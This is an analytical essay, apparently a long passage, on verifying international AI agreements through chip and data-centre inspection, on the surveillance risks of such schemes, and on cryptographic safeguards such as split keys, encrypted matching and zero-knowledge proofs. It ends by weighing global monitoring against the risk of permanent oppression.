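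By the start of December 2026, the call had led to more meetings but no institution. Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards within days and cited the IAEA as a model for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting negotiations. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* says nobody has settled whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers. The UN General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, ahead of a larger one in May 2027.

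At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. He wanted the framework in place by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to secure agreement on it.

In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate an earlier UN agreement on digital technology, recalls that some developing countries suspected that safety rules for AI were a way to deny them the technology. They had in mind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

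### What the AI proposals would inspect

Researchers have worked out verification in far more detail than diplomats have. Most proposals focus on the specialised chips used to train advanced AI, because companies need thousands of them, only a few firms can make them, and the data centres that hold them are hard to hide.

The most demanding plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop its development for as long as necessary, possibly decades. They set limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

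- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden. This is below the level of some models that already existed in 2025.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the training in writing beforehand.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit but four years to reach the upper one. An unmonitored group could therefore train a small model in secret, but would need years to train a forbidden one.

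Other plans would set looser limits and require less inspection. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with lists of chips and ask for access if they didn't match. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters of chips, perhaps by checking a few randomly chosen racks for tampering.

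*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six fairly independent ways to check what thousands of chips have done over several months. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying.

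The monitoring equipment still needs a lot of development, so governments that wanted to start soon would have to rely more on people. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors with access to data centres can often replace technology that isn't ready. These inspections would be more intrusive for the companies, but less so for their employees.

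In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They compare checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and say that all of them need more testing before the two countries could adopt a practical arrangement. It is mildly encouraging that experts from both countries can agree on a list of options, though they don't speak for their governments.

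### Do these proposals amount to global surveillance?

Defenders of these plans say that a data-centre inspector could count chips without watching people, just as a nuclear inspector measures uranium. Very few individuals own 16 H100s. Governments already inspect many businesses continuously. Scher and colleagues point out that in the United States, nuclear power stations have resident government inspectors and slaughterhouses can't operate without one present.

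Critics reply that the scope of monitoring would grow. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong anyway.

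The draft treaty would prevent this by restricting research into better training methods and chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. To enforce these restrictions, governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so the treaty would protect the privacy of billions of people partly by closely monitoring this small group.

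Some verification equipment could also do more than count operations. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that uses devices to copy the traffic between chips. The system separates collecting evidence from evaluating it, which is a sensible division of powers. But it could also confirm that a data centre runs only approved models for permitted purposes. If people come to do much of their thinking and writing with AI, a government that decides which models they may use will have a great deal of power over them, even if it never reads their messages.

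Critics also doubt that governments would pay for the most private version of these monitoring systems. A cheap system that records too much may be easier to build than one that reveals only whether a rule was broken. The UN's scientific panel and the companies' leaders want stronger controls soon, and rushing would make the cheap system more tempting.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their treaty, but argue that the alternative is worse. They expect that without an agreement, a private company would build superintelligence, which might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument is strong for anyone who believes that superintelligence is near and that its makers could control it, but someone who doubts either point has less reason to accept the research controls. The chip inspections are easier to justify because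 they expose much less about individuals than the research controls do.

The term "global surveillance" therefore misdescribes the narrower plans, though it partly fits the draft treaty. All of them involve far less surveillance than Bostrom's freedom tags. They also wouldn't do what he wants the tags to do, because an inspector who counts chips can't see someone using an existing model to make a virus.

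### How the designs score on the four outside checks

The scores below are rough estimates of how well someone could use each outside check against abuse of the monitoring system. The body that the 22 leaders want can't be scored until someone specifies what it would do.

| Design | Refuge | Witnesses | Foreign courts | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban network | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
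| IAEA | Strong | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| Brazil and Argentina | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| States' own satellites | Strong | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| Open Skies | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial since 2021 |
| AI warning deal described by Daley | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Single global regime | None | None | None | None |

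Foreign courts score low because states have immunity, which international organisations normally share. In 2016 an American appeals court dismissed a claim against the United Nations by victims of the cholera epidemic that its peacekeepers had brought to Haiti. A company or researcher falsely accused by an international AI inspectorate might also have nowhere to sue. Daley's plan scores slightly higher because national law would bind the companies, so they could at least challenge their own government at home. A treaty could improve the score by creating an independent tribunal open to individuals.

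The test-ban network has many witnesses because more than 180 governments can examine the same readings. The IAEA and the joint secretariat in Daley's plan would show raw data to fewer people in return for better access.

The draft AI treaty scores only "partial" on refuge because an AI researcher who fled one member state would find the same restrictions in another. Everyone else could emigrate as before. Its score for rivals is also lower because its members would try to stop any outside country from developing more advanced AI, so a competitor could not overtake them in that field. Members would still compete in other ways, and their armies and police would stay separate.

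### Collusion, vetoes and withdrawal

Governments that share monitoring can also share an interest in abusing it. The Five Eyes agencies already pool so much intelligence that their separate laws protect people less than they seem to. Adding members makes a secret deal harder only if their interests differ. Under the draft AI treaty, a council would make policy and appoint the head of the technical body, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Each could block the other, which would protect the two governments from each other but would not protect a researcher whom both want to silence.

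Keeping the scope of monitoring narrow is probably the best protection when governments collude. If every member of the test-ban organisation conspired, they could hide an explosion or invent one, but they would learn nothing about a dissident. A list of AI researchers with notes from their interviews would be much more useful to them.

Requiring more governments to agree makes abuse harder, but it also makes a justified inspection easier to block. In November 2026, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to continue for two more years. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so one government can block them.

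The draft AI treaty requires consensus for its council's decisions, including approval of surprise inspections. The United States or China could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own data centres, and the other would have to rely on its spies. Arms-control treaties use different rules. If the test-ban treaty took effect, an on-site inspection would need 30 votes from a council of 51. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. That makes inspections hard to block, but no member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century, partly because governments feared the political consequences of making an accusation.

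Countries can also leave shared monitoring systems. A state that leaves the test-ban organisation takes its own stations with it, but stations in neighbouring countries can still detect its explosions. When Russia left Open Skies, the flights over its territory stopped. AI monitoring would fall somewhere between the two, because after a withdrawal satellite images could still show a large data centre and its power lines, but not what the chips inside were doing.

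Scher and colleagues would deter countries from leaving the treaty by denying chips and chipmaking equipment to those outside it. They also suggest chips that the council could switch off remotely, which would give whoever controlled the switch a dangerous power over everyone else's computers. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That reduces the danger of abuse but might give a departing country time to disconnect its chips. Destroying the chips in advance would be safer in this respect, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, but nobody could use the chips in the meantime.

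## Technical limits on what any one monitor can see

An inspector who counts AI chips learns little about the people who use them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano worries that anyone might one day be able to destroy the world easily with one person's share of humanity's resources. In *Surveil things, not people* (2018), he writes that, as a general rule, he would rather society watched the dangerous things than the people.

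The rule works only if the list of dangerous things is short and nobody can secretly make them from things that aren't on it. Nuclear weapons nearly meet these conditions. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* points out that the average person has no reason to trade in uranium, so monitoring that trade hardly intrudes on anyone. Biology is harder to monitor because dangerous and harmless work may differ only at the molecular scale. The institute concedes that monitoring it might mean people lose the privacy of their homes.

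*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses "recipe for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions that would let a few people with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks somebody will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions. If the recipe used only common ingredients, monitoring those ingredients would amount to monitoring the people who use them.

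### Garfinkel's sniffer dog

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of technology, argued in a 2018 talk that better technology could make surveillance both less intrusive and more accountable. He gave the example of a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without other tools, she can find out only by opening the bag, which also shows her everything else in it. With a sniffer dog, she can open only the bags that make it bark. The owner can also see that she used a dog and hear whether it barked.

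Garfinkel thinks software could examine the data and show a human only what looks suspicious. Staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) looked up their partners and former partners often enough to have a word for it, "LoveInt", and a program has no motive to do this. One program is also easier to audit than thousands of officers, and it is easier to measure how often it is wrong.

His dog never makes a mistake, which he admits is an idealisation. The ombudsman of New South Wales reviewed the use of drug-detection dogs in 2006 and found that police had discovered no drugs in about three-quarters of the searches that followed a dog's signal. Errors matter even more when almost everyone is innocent. Suppose a program screened eight billion people, caught all of Bostrom's roughly 8,000 would-be attackers, and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about eight million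 innocent people, or a thousand for each attacker. Somebody would have to investigate those eight million people, although everyone else would keep their privacy.

### Splitting a key among several authorities

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key so that any chosen number of holders must cooperate to use it. With a rule that any two holders are enough, it works like this:

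1. The key is a number, say 7. Somebody draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*.
2. Each holder gets one point on the line. The first gets the height at *x* = 1, which is 10, the second gets 13 and the third gets 16.
3. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One holder alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

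A rule that requires five holders uses a curve that takes five points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so four holders together learn nothing about the secret.

If the holders combined their shares on one computer, whoever controlled it could keep the key and read everything from then on. In a better design, each holder applies a share to one encrypted file, and combining the partial results opens only that file, without rebuilding the key.

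Organisations already use split keys. Seven people from different countries hold smartcards that protect a backup of the master key for the internet's address system, and five of them must combine their cards to restore it. The US government applied the idea to surveillance in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which was meant to encrypt phone calls while letting police listen with a warrant. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key, but both answered to the president. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the police access and keep the encryption, and the government later abandoned the chip.

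Splitting a key also creates a risk that nobody can use it. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, had to annul its election in November 2025 because one of three trustees had lost his part of the key, and counting the votes required all three parts. The association held the election again and changed the rule so that any two parts would be enough.

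### Nine states with keys

Suppose nine states each hold a key to a global monitoring system, perhaps through a treaty body. At any given time, each state has a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If opening a file takes five keys, abuse is possible whenever at least five states are corrupt. There are 126 ways to choose five states from nine, so the chance that exactly five are corrupt is 126 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.7 per cent. Including the chances of six, seven, eight and nine brings the total to about 2 per cent.

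Honest states can refuse a justified request out of caution, rivalry or confusion. Suppose each refuses with a probability of 20 per cent.

| Keys needed | Chance that abuse is possible | Chance that a justified request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.002% | 56% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.00005% | 87% |

Requiring eight keys instead of five makes abuse about a thousand times less likely, but more than half of justified requests would then fail. A system meant to catch someone preparing a pandemic could not work with that failure rate. The best number of keys depends on whether it is worse to allow abuse or to block a justified request. A search through private messages might need seven keys, while an alarm about an unusual DNA order might need only five.

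These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each state is honest or corrupt independently of the others. Suppose that five of the nine states belong to an alliance like the Five Eyes and are always honest or corrupt together. Under the five-key rule, the chance that abuse is possible rises from 2 per cent to 20 per cent, because the alliance holds enough keys by itself. Under the eight-key rule, it rises to about 0.5 per cent, nearly 300 times the original figure. If one authority commanded all nine holders, the chance would be 20 per cent under every rule in the table. Splitting the keys among more holders would therefore add little protection against abuse by a single global regime.

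### Finding a match without reading the lists

Police sometimes want to know who appears on several lists. In the "High Country Bandits" case, the FBI collected about 150,000 phone numbers from cell towers near three robbed banks and looked for one that had been near all three when the robberies happened. It found a robber's phone, but it also obtained the numbers of nearly 150,000 people who were not involved.

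*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) describes how several agencies could find the matching phone number without reading the others. The method combines random encryption, which makes the same number look different each time, with consistent encryption, which always turns a number into the same string when the keys are the same. Agencies can add and remove layers of either kind in any order, like padlocks on one box.

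1. A database stores the phone numbers under a random layer for each agency. Nobody can tell whether two entries are the same phone.
2. The first agency removes its random layer from every entry and adds a consistent one, using a temporary key. The other agencies' layers still hide the numbers.
3. The other agencies do the same in turn.
4. Every entry now has only consistent layers, so a phone that was near all three banks appears as the same string on all three lists. The agencies count the strings that match.
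5. If there are only a few, the agencies unlock those and delete their temporary keys. If there are too many, any agency can delete its key beforehand, and nobody can read the matches.

In a test on 150,000 entries, with three computers acting as agencies, this took 10.5 minutes, compared with almost two hours for an earlier version. The delay would hardly matter in a robbery investigation.

Segal and colleagues also tested a search for a suspect's contacts, their contacts, and so on. If everyone has 30 contacts, three steps bring in about 27,000 people. To limit this, the search stops at numbers with too many contacts, such as a pizza restaurant's, whose callers probably don't know each other. Using data from a Slovak social network, they collected 27,338 encrypted entries in under two minutes. The agencies could then match these against another list and decrypt only the entries on both.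 The phone companies would know which of their customers' numbers they had handed over encrypted, so they could notice if the searches became too broad.

SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders, uses a similar method. It scrambles short pieces of each order with the help of several servers that each hold part of a key, then compares them with a list of dangerous sequences scrambled in the same way. The servers can't read the order, and the customer can't read the list, which attackers might otherwise use as a guide. Its developers reported in 2024 that they had run it on 67 million letters of DNA made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China.

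In December 2025 Alan Sherman and colleagues published a security analysis of SecureDNA. They found that its servers couldn't verify who was contacting them, though they didn't break the encryption. With the help of one corrupted server, an attacker could have got round the query limits that keep the list secret. The developers changed the software. This weakness is fairly typical, since attackers often find it easier to get round good encryption than to break it.

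### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Arms-control inspectors have a harder problem. A country that promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead could hand over a fake, but it won't let foreigners look inside a real one. A zero-knowledge proof is a way to convince somebody that a statement is true without telling them anything else. In *A Zero-knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one that works on a physical object:

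1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is real, for example by picking one at random from missiles in service.
2. The host country prepares sets of neutron detectors in secret, and loads each detector with a starting count. Together these counts form the negative of a picture of a real warhead. Where 300 neutrons would pass through, the detector starts at 700, and where 800 would pass through, it starts at 200.
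3. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the warhead they are checking.
4. A machine sends neutrons through both objects, and the detectors add them to their starting counts.
5. If the second warhead matches the first, every detector behind both reads about 1,000, and the inspectors see a blank picture. If a part is missing and 500 neutrons pass where 300 should, that detector reads 1,200.

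The host could load one set of detectors to match a fake warhead. But half the time the inspectors would put that set behind the reference warhead, where it would give the wrong reading. The host's chance of cheating this way ten times in a row without being caught is one in 1,024.

The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Glaser, Goldston and two other physicists tested the principle with blocks of steel and aluminium, and the detectors showed whether two arrangements were the same without revealing the arrangements themselves. No treaty has used the method on real warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so the two countries currently have no inspections in which to try it. The method also can't find a warhead that the host has hidden somewhere else.

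Zero-knowledge proofs about digital records are much further along. In July 2025 Google released free software that lets people prove they are over 18 without giving their name or date of birth. AI verification may eventually use similar proofs.

Garfinkel describes another use, based on work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll. An agency could prove that it was still applying the search rule the public had approved, without publishing details that would help criminals avoid it. This would make it harder for a commander to change the rule quietly, but only if someone outside the agency could check the proof and object when it failed.

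### Nielsen's provably beneficial surveillance

In his notes on Bostrom's paper, Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could increase liberty, a goal he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". By "beneficial" he means that the system would detect and stop catastrophes while people kept freedoms at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere, because no proof can cover everything that happens in the real world.

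Nielsen offers the idea as a counterpart to provably safe AI. It seems to him that provably safe AI works only if good actors build the most powerful systems, whereas surveillance might also stop bad actors. He is surprised that Apple and the NSA have done relatively little harm to individuals, given that they know much more about people than the Stasi did. He doesn't propose either as a model, but he wants to know why they have been less harmful than the Stasi and whether designers could prevent the harm they still do.

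He is encouraged by how badly most surveillance systems are designed. They usually have little outside oversight, seldom give part of the work to people with different motives, and often face no effective competition. Changing any of these might prevent many of the worst abuses, and he thinks few people have explored how.

All three improvements require people whom the regime doesn't control. Nielsen also says that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, and he considers this an advantage because a monopoly could stop bad actors everywhere. But a worldwide monopoly would have no competitors or outside overseers, so his idea is more promising for monitoring shared among states than for a single global regime. Apple shows restraint partly because its customers can leave, and the NSA partly because of courts and journalists, so neither is good evidence of how a monitor without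 such pressures would behave.

### What cryptography cannot do

Cryptography offers no way to determine what a system should look for. The method that found a bank robber's phone near three banks would work equally well on phones near three protest marches, while hiding the identity of everyone who had attended only one or two.

In 2021, Apple planned to compare photos that people uploaded to iCloud with a list of known child abuse images. It could have opened the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. Critics said governments would demand that other images be added to the list. Apple promised to use only images listed by child-protection groups in at least two countries, which is a sensible way to share control of the list. It still dropped the plan in December 2022, and later said that scanning for one kind of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

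Collusion can also defeat the mathematical protections. Segal and colleagues assume that the agencies follow the agreed steps, that they don't all conspire, and that no phone company secretly helps them. If all the agencies did conspire, people would be no better protected than they are now. The tested version also doesn't prevent a dishonest official from altering the phone records to incriminate somebody. Outsiders might never notice a conspiracy. The Foresight Institute observes that other watchers could see an illegal arrest but not an illegal disclosure, and that a system that hides private data from the public also hides how officials misuse it.

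A well-designed surveillance system cannot stop a government from building a worse one. Around 2000 William Binney, a senior NSA official, developed a prototype called ThinThread, which kept people's data encrypted until a judge found probable cause to suspect them of a serious crime. According to the Foresight Institute, the NSA cancelled it and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked those protections. The institute favours a network of monitors that watch one another, but it admits that any power able to build a restrained version could also build an unrestrained one. Encrypting phones also does not stop a microphone on a street corner from recording a conversation there.

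None of these methods gives anyone a place to flee. If all the key-holders honestly apply a law against insulting the ruler, the system will identify a woman who broke it without exposing anyone else's messages. When the keys belong to nine independent states, a state that refuses to help find her might also take her in. Under a single global regime, an official who refused to use his key would have no other country to offer her, and he might soon need refuge too.

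## Weighing permanent oppression against catastrophe

A government deciding whether to support worldwide monitoring has to compare two disasters that have never happened: an attack that wrecks civilisation because nobody was watching the attackers, and a surveillance regime that oppressive rulers take over and control permanently.

### A break-even rule

A regime is worth its danger if *R* > *b* × *C*, where *R* is the yearly risk of catastrophe it removes, *C* is the yearly risk of permanent capture it adds, and *b* is how bad permanent capture is relative to catastrophe. If capture is twice as bad as catastrophe (*b* = 2), a regime that adds 0.1 percentage points of capture risk must remove more than 0.2 points of catastrophe risk.

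All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.20 per cent if governments do nothing new. A single global regime cuts that risk to 0.05 per cent but adds a 0.10 per cent risk of permanent capture. A plural system, which divides the monitoring among independent authorities, cuts the catastrophe risk to 0.08 per cent and adds a 0.01 per cent risk of capture. The last four columns show the catastrophe risk plus *b* times the capture risk, so lower is better.

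| Choice | Catastrophe risk | Added capture risk | *b* = 0.25 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2 | *b* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single global regime | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.55 |
| Plural system | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.083 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The single regime lowers catastrophe risk by 0.15 points and raises capture risk by 0.10, so it beats doing nothing if capture is less than 1.5 times as bad as catastrophe. Compared with the plural system, it lowers catastrophe risk by only 0.03 points more and raises capture risk by 0.09 more, so it is better only if capture is less than a third as bad as catastrophe. The plural system is the best of the three if *b*, the badness of capture relative to catastrophe, is between a third and 12. Above 12, doing nothing is best.

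Someone who thinks the two disasters are equally bad would therefore choose the single regime if the only alternative were doing nothing, but reject it if the plural system were available. But if vetoes and quarrels meant that the plural system cut the catastrophe risk only to 0.15 per cent, the single regime would be better whenever *b* was below about 1.1.

Cold War arguments often left out the third option too. The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender to the Soviet Union. He argued that the balance of terror was already a third possibility and might last until both sides disarmed under inspection. He also warned that the West could end up "both Red and Dead". A global surveillance regime could likewise add a risk of capture without preventing the catastrophe.

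The rule leaves out everyday harms and benefits. Bostrom thinks his High-tech Panopticon could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, but that people who are always being recorded might become guarded and conventional. The example also counts only the capture risk that a regime adds, and doing nothing has a capture risk too. Hadshar (2025) argues in *Extreme power concentration* that advanced AI could concentrate power far more than anything has so far. If shared inspections of AI data centres made that less likely, they might reduce the total risk of capture. They would then be worth having for any value of *b*, as long as they didn't make a catastrophe more likely.

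### How bad permanent oppression would be

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) classes both permanent oppression and extinction as existential catastrophes, because they destroy humanity's long-term potential. He describes an unrecoverable dystopia as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form", and he thinks such a world would have little or no value.

In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord says that oppression is an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's chances of a good future. It wouldn't have to last millions of years to do that. A regime that lasted until an asteroid killed everyone would qualify. If a regime fell after 300 years and left people as able as before to build something better, Ord would call it a dark age. People deciding whether to set up a global regime couldn't know which of these outcomes they were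 risking.

"Catastrophe" covers an equally wide range. Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, would leave nearly seven billion people alive. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari recalls Derek Parfit's comparison of a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first could eventually rebuild.

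Suppose, again only for illustration, that oppression takes away 30 per cent of the value of each life. If the catastrophe would kill everybody, *b* is 0.3. If it would kill 15 per cent and the rest would soon recover, *b* is 0.3 ÷ 0.15, or 2. Both figures count only the people alive at the time. Nine later generations of the same size would also suffer under permanent oppression but not in a world that had recovered, and including them raises *b* from 2 to 20. With the risks in the table, the single regime is narrowly best when *b* is 0.3, the plural system when it is 2, and doing nothing when it is 20. So people who agree about what life under the regime would be like could still disagree about whether to build it.

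Thirty per cent could be far too low. Ord's dystopia has almost no value, which makes *b* about 1 when the alternative is extinction. 80,000 Hours says that being stuck in such a regime could be worse than extinction, which would be true if most lives under it were worse than no life. Some past regimes were probably that bad for many of their victims. But most East Germans, whom the Stasi watched closely, surely had lives they wanted to keep.

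Bertrand Russell thought the possibility of recovery was a reason to prefer oppression to extinction. Christianity Today, which strongly disagreed with him, quoted a 1958 report in *Time* that he expected nuclear disarmament to lead to Communist domination but preferred this to nuclear war. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, he recalls debating the question with Hook, who, by Russell's account, would rather have seen humanity die out than live under worldwide Russian rule. Russell replied that nobody knows the future and that a surviving humanity might one day do much better than it ever had. As an example, he cited the Mongol ruler Genghis Khan, whom he thought horrible, and Kublai Khan, who reigned only about a generation later and whom he thought admirable.

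Russell's Mongol example is weak evidence about a regime with no rivals, because the empire had split into rival states by Kublai's time. Russell half admitted the weakness when he noted that Hook could have cited other examples against him. Hook had a better argument about recovery. He pointed out that resistance to Hitler had relied on countries that were still free or hostile to him. A world government with the only nuclear weapons could order people to hand over resisters and threaten to destroy any community that sheltered them.

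Still, oppression, unlike extinction, may leave a chance of recovery. If people would eventually escape with probability *p* and lose little of their long-term potential in the meantime, the expected loss from oppression on Ord's view is about 1 − *p* times the loss from extinction. In the example, the single regime would have a lower expected loss than the plural system only if *p* were more than two-thirds. Russell's hope for the future is far from enough to show that *p* is that high, particularly if AI could keep a ruler's aims in force after his death.

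### Building the system before the danger is visible

Governments could avoid the risk of capture for now by waiting until a weapon appears that justifies the surveillance. Bostrom doubts they would have time to set it up then. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Negotiators need time to explain why an agreement is necessary and to work out its details. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Negotiators also might not be able to explain the danger without telling attackers how to cause it.

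Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking important laboratory materials and checking the customers of biotechnology companies. These add little risk of capture and would be useful even if no black ball appeared. But they cover only some dangers, and he thinks a general defence might need the full surveillance system ready in advance.

His compromise is to build the system and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", dangerous even if nobody intended to turn the key. He quotes a 2013 warning by the writer Julian Sanchez about cameras in every home that the police could turn on only with a warrant. The police might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could misuse them.

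Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept unusually complete population records, including people's religion. The German occupiers used them to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews did not survive the war. Historians also give other reasons for the high death toll, but the records clearly contributed. In 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry, and in 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the central records. Under a single global regime, there would be no foreign air force to bomb the records, and the regime could keep copies in many places.

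Standby surveillance also involves a tradeoff between speed and oversight that better rules can't fully remove. If a weapon could spread within hours, officials would have to be able to turn the system on within hours, leaving courts, legislatures and the public very little time to stop someone who turned it on for a bad reason. Requiring several countries to approve would help, but each approval would add delay. A stored system that took a month to install would be much safer from a coup, but nearly useless against a fast attack.

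Bostrom's best reply is that waiting may also lead to tyranny. He expects that if attacks destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government would then build its surveillance system in a panic. A careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt that system and so reduce the risk of totalitarianism.

Suppose a system built in a panic has a 20 per cent chance of leading to permanent capture and a carefully designed one has a 5 per cent chance. Building the careful system now reduces the risk of capture only if the chance of a panic would otherwise be more than 25 per cent. This calculation also assumes that officials would keep the safeguards during a panic. The NSA had ThinThread before the attacks of September 2001 and still ended up with a system without its privacy protections. One case doesn't prove that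 safeguards are always dropped, but it makes Bostrom's hope look rather optimistic.

Choosing a plural system by mistake would also be easier to correct than choosing a global regime by mistake. If a plural system proved too weak, governments could centralise it later, whereas the rulers of a captured global regime would not let anyone divide it. This is a good reason to start with a plural system, unless the first serious attack would come before governments could centralise the system.

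### Tabarrok's argument that a global state raises the risk

Everything so far assumes that a global regime would make catastrophe less likely. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that it would plausibly do the opposite. If the yearly risk rose from 0.20 to 0.25 per cent, for example, the regime would fail the break-even test even if it never oppressed anybody. He has four main reasons:

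- The events closest to Bostrom's threshold were the work of states. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity.
- A government responsible for preventing every catastrophe must first stay in power. It would therefore crush dissent, blame scapegoats and suppress even harmless inventions that might make someone else powerful.
- The power to prevent catastrophes doesn't ensure that a government will use it for that. Most states could stop subsidising fossil fuels tomorrow, but they don't, because the subsidies benefit influential groups.
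- The regime would want nuclear weapons to deter rebels and AI to watch everybody. It would look for more dangerous technology to keep its lead, while preventing others from developing defences.

The record of state killing can't show what small groups would do with a cheap pandemic weapon, because until now only states have had the means to kill on that scale. But it does show how a captured regime could itself cause a catastrophe. If a world regime killed the same share of its people as the Khmer Rouge did, about two billion would die, well over Bostrom's threshold. Anyone applying the break-even rule should add that possibility to the regime's catastrophe risk.

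The claim about weapons is more doubtful. The Soviet Union built its huge germ programme for use against foreign enemies, which a world state wouldn't have. Tabarrok replies that some of history's deadliest wars were civil wars, so a world state might still prepare for one. It might, but a government fighting rebels on its own territory has an obvious reason not to release a plague there.

He proposes faster and broader technological progress instead. He assumes that every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, as a virus has a vaccine, and argues that drawing many balls at once makes a black ball less likely to come out before its antidote. If an urn of 100 balls contains one weapon and its antidote, and inventors draw one ball at a time, the weapon comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, there is a 9 per cent chance that both come out together and about a 45 per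 cent chance that the weapon comes first. Drawing 50 at a time reduces the chance that the weapon comes first to about 25 per cent.

Probably the strongest objection to this model came from a commenter on the essay, who argued that discovering a weapon and its antidote on the same day doesn't make anyone safe, because an attacker may need to use the weapon only once, while the antidote may have to reach everybody. Tabarrok replied that something counts as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the weapon when both appear together. This answers the objection by narrowing the definition of an antidote, but it leaves open how many weapons have antidotes that good.

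Some readers also thought he had made the political choice too stark. One noted that the world could have strong global rules on particular dangers without a global government. The commenter who had criticised the antidote model suggested that the danger might be unusually high only for a limited period, so strict surveillance of certain activities could be temporary. Tabarrok replied that this works only if people have a reliable way to take the powers back. He is right about a single authority, which could refuse to give them up. Temporary powers are more believable in a system of independent states, because each could withdraw its own sensors or keys.

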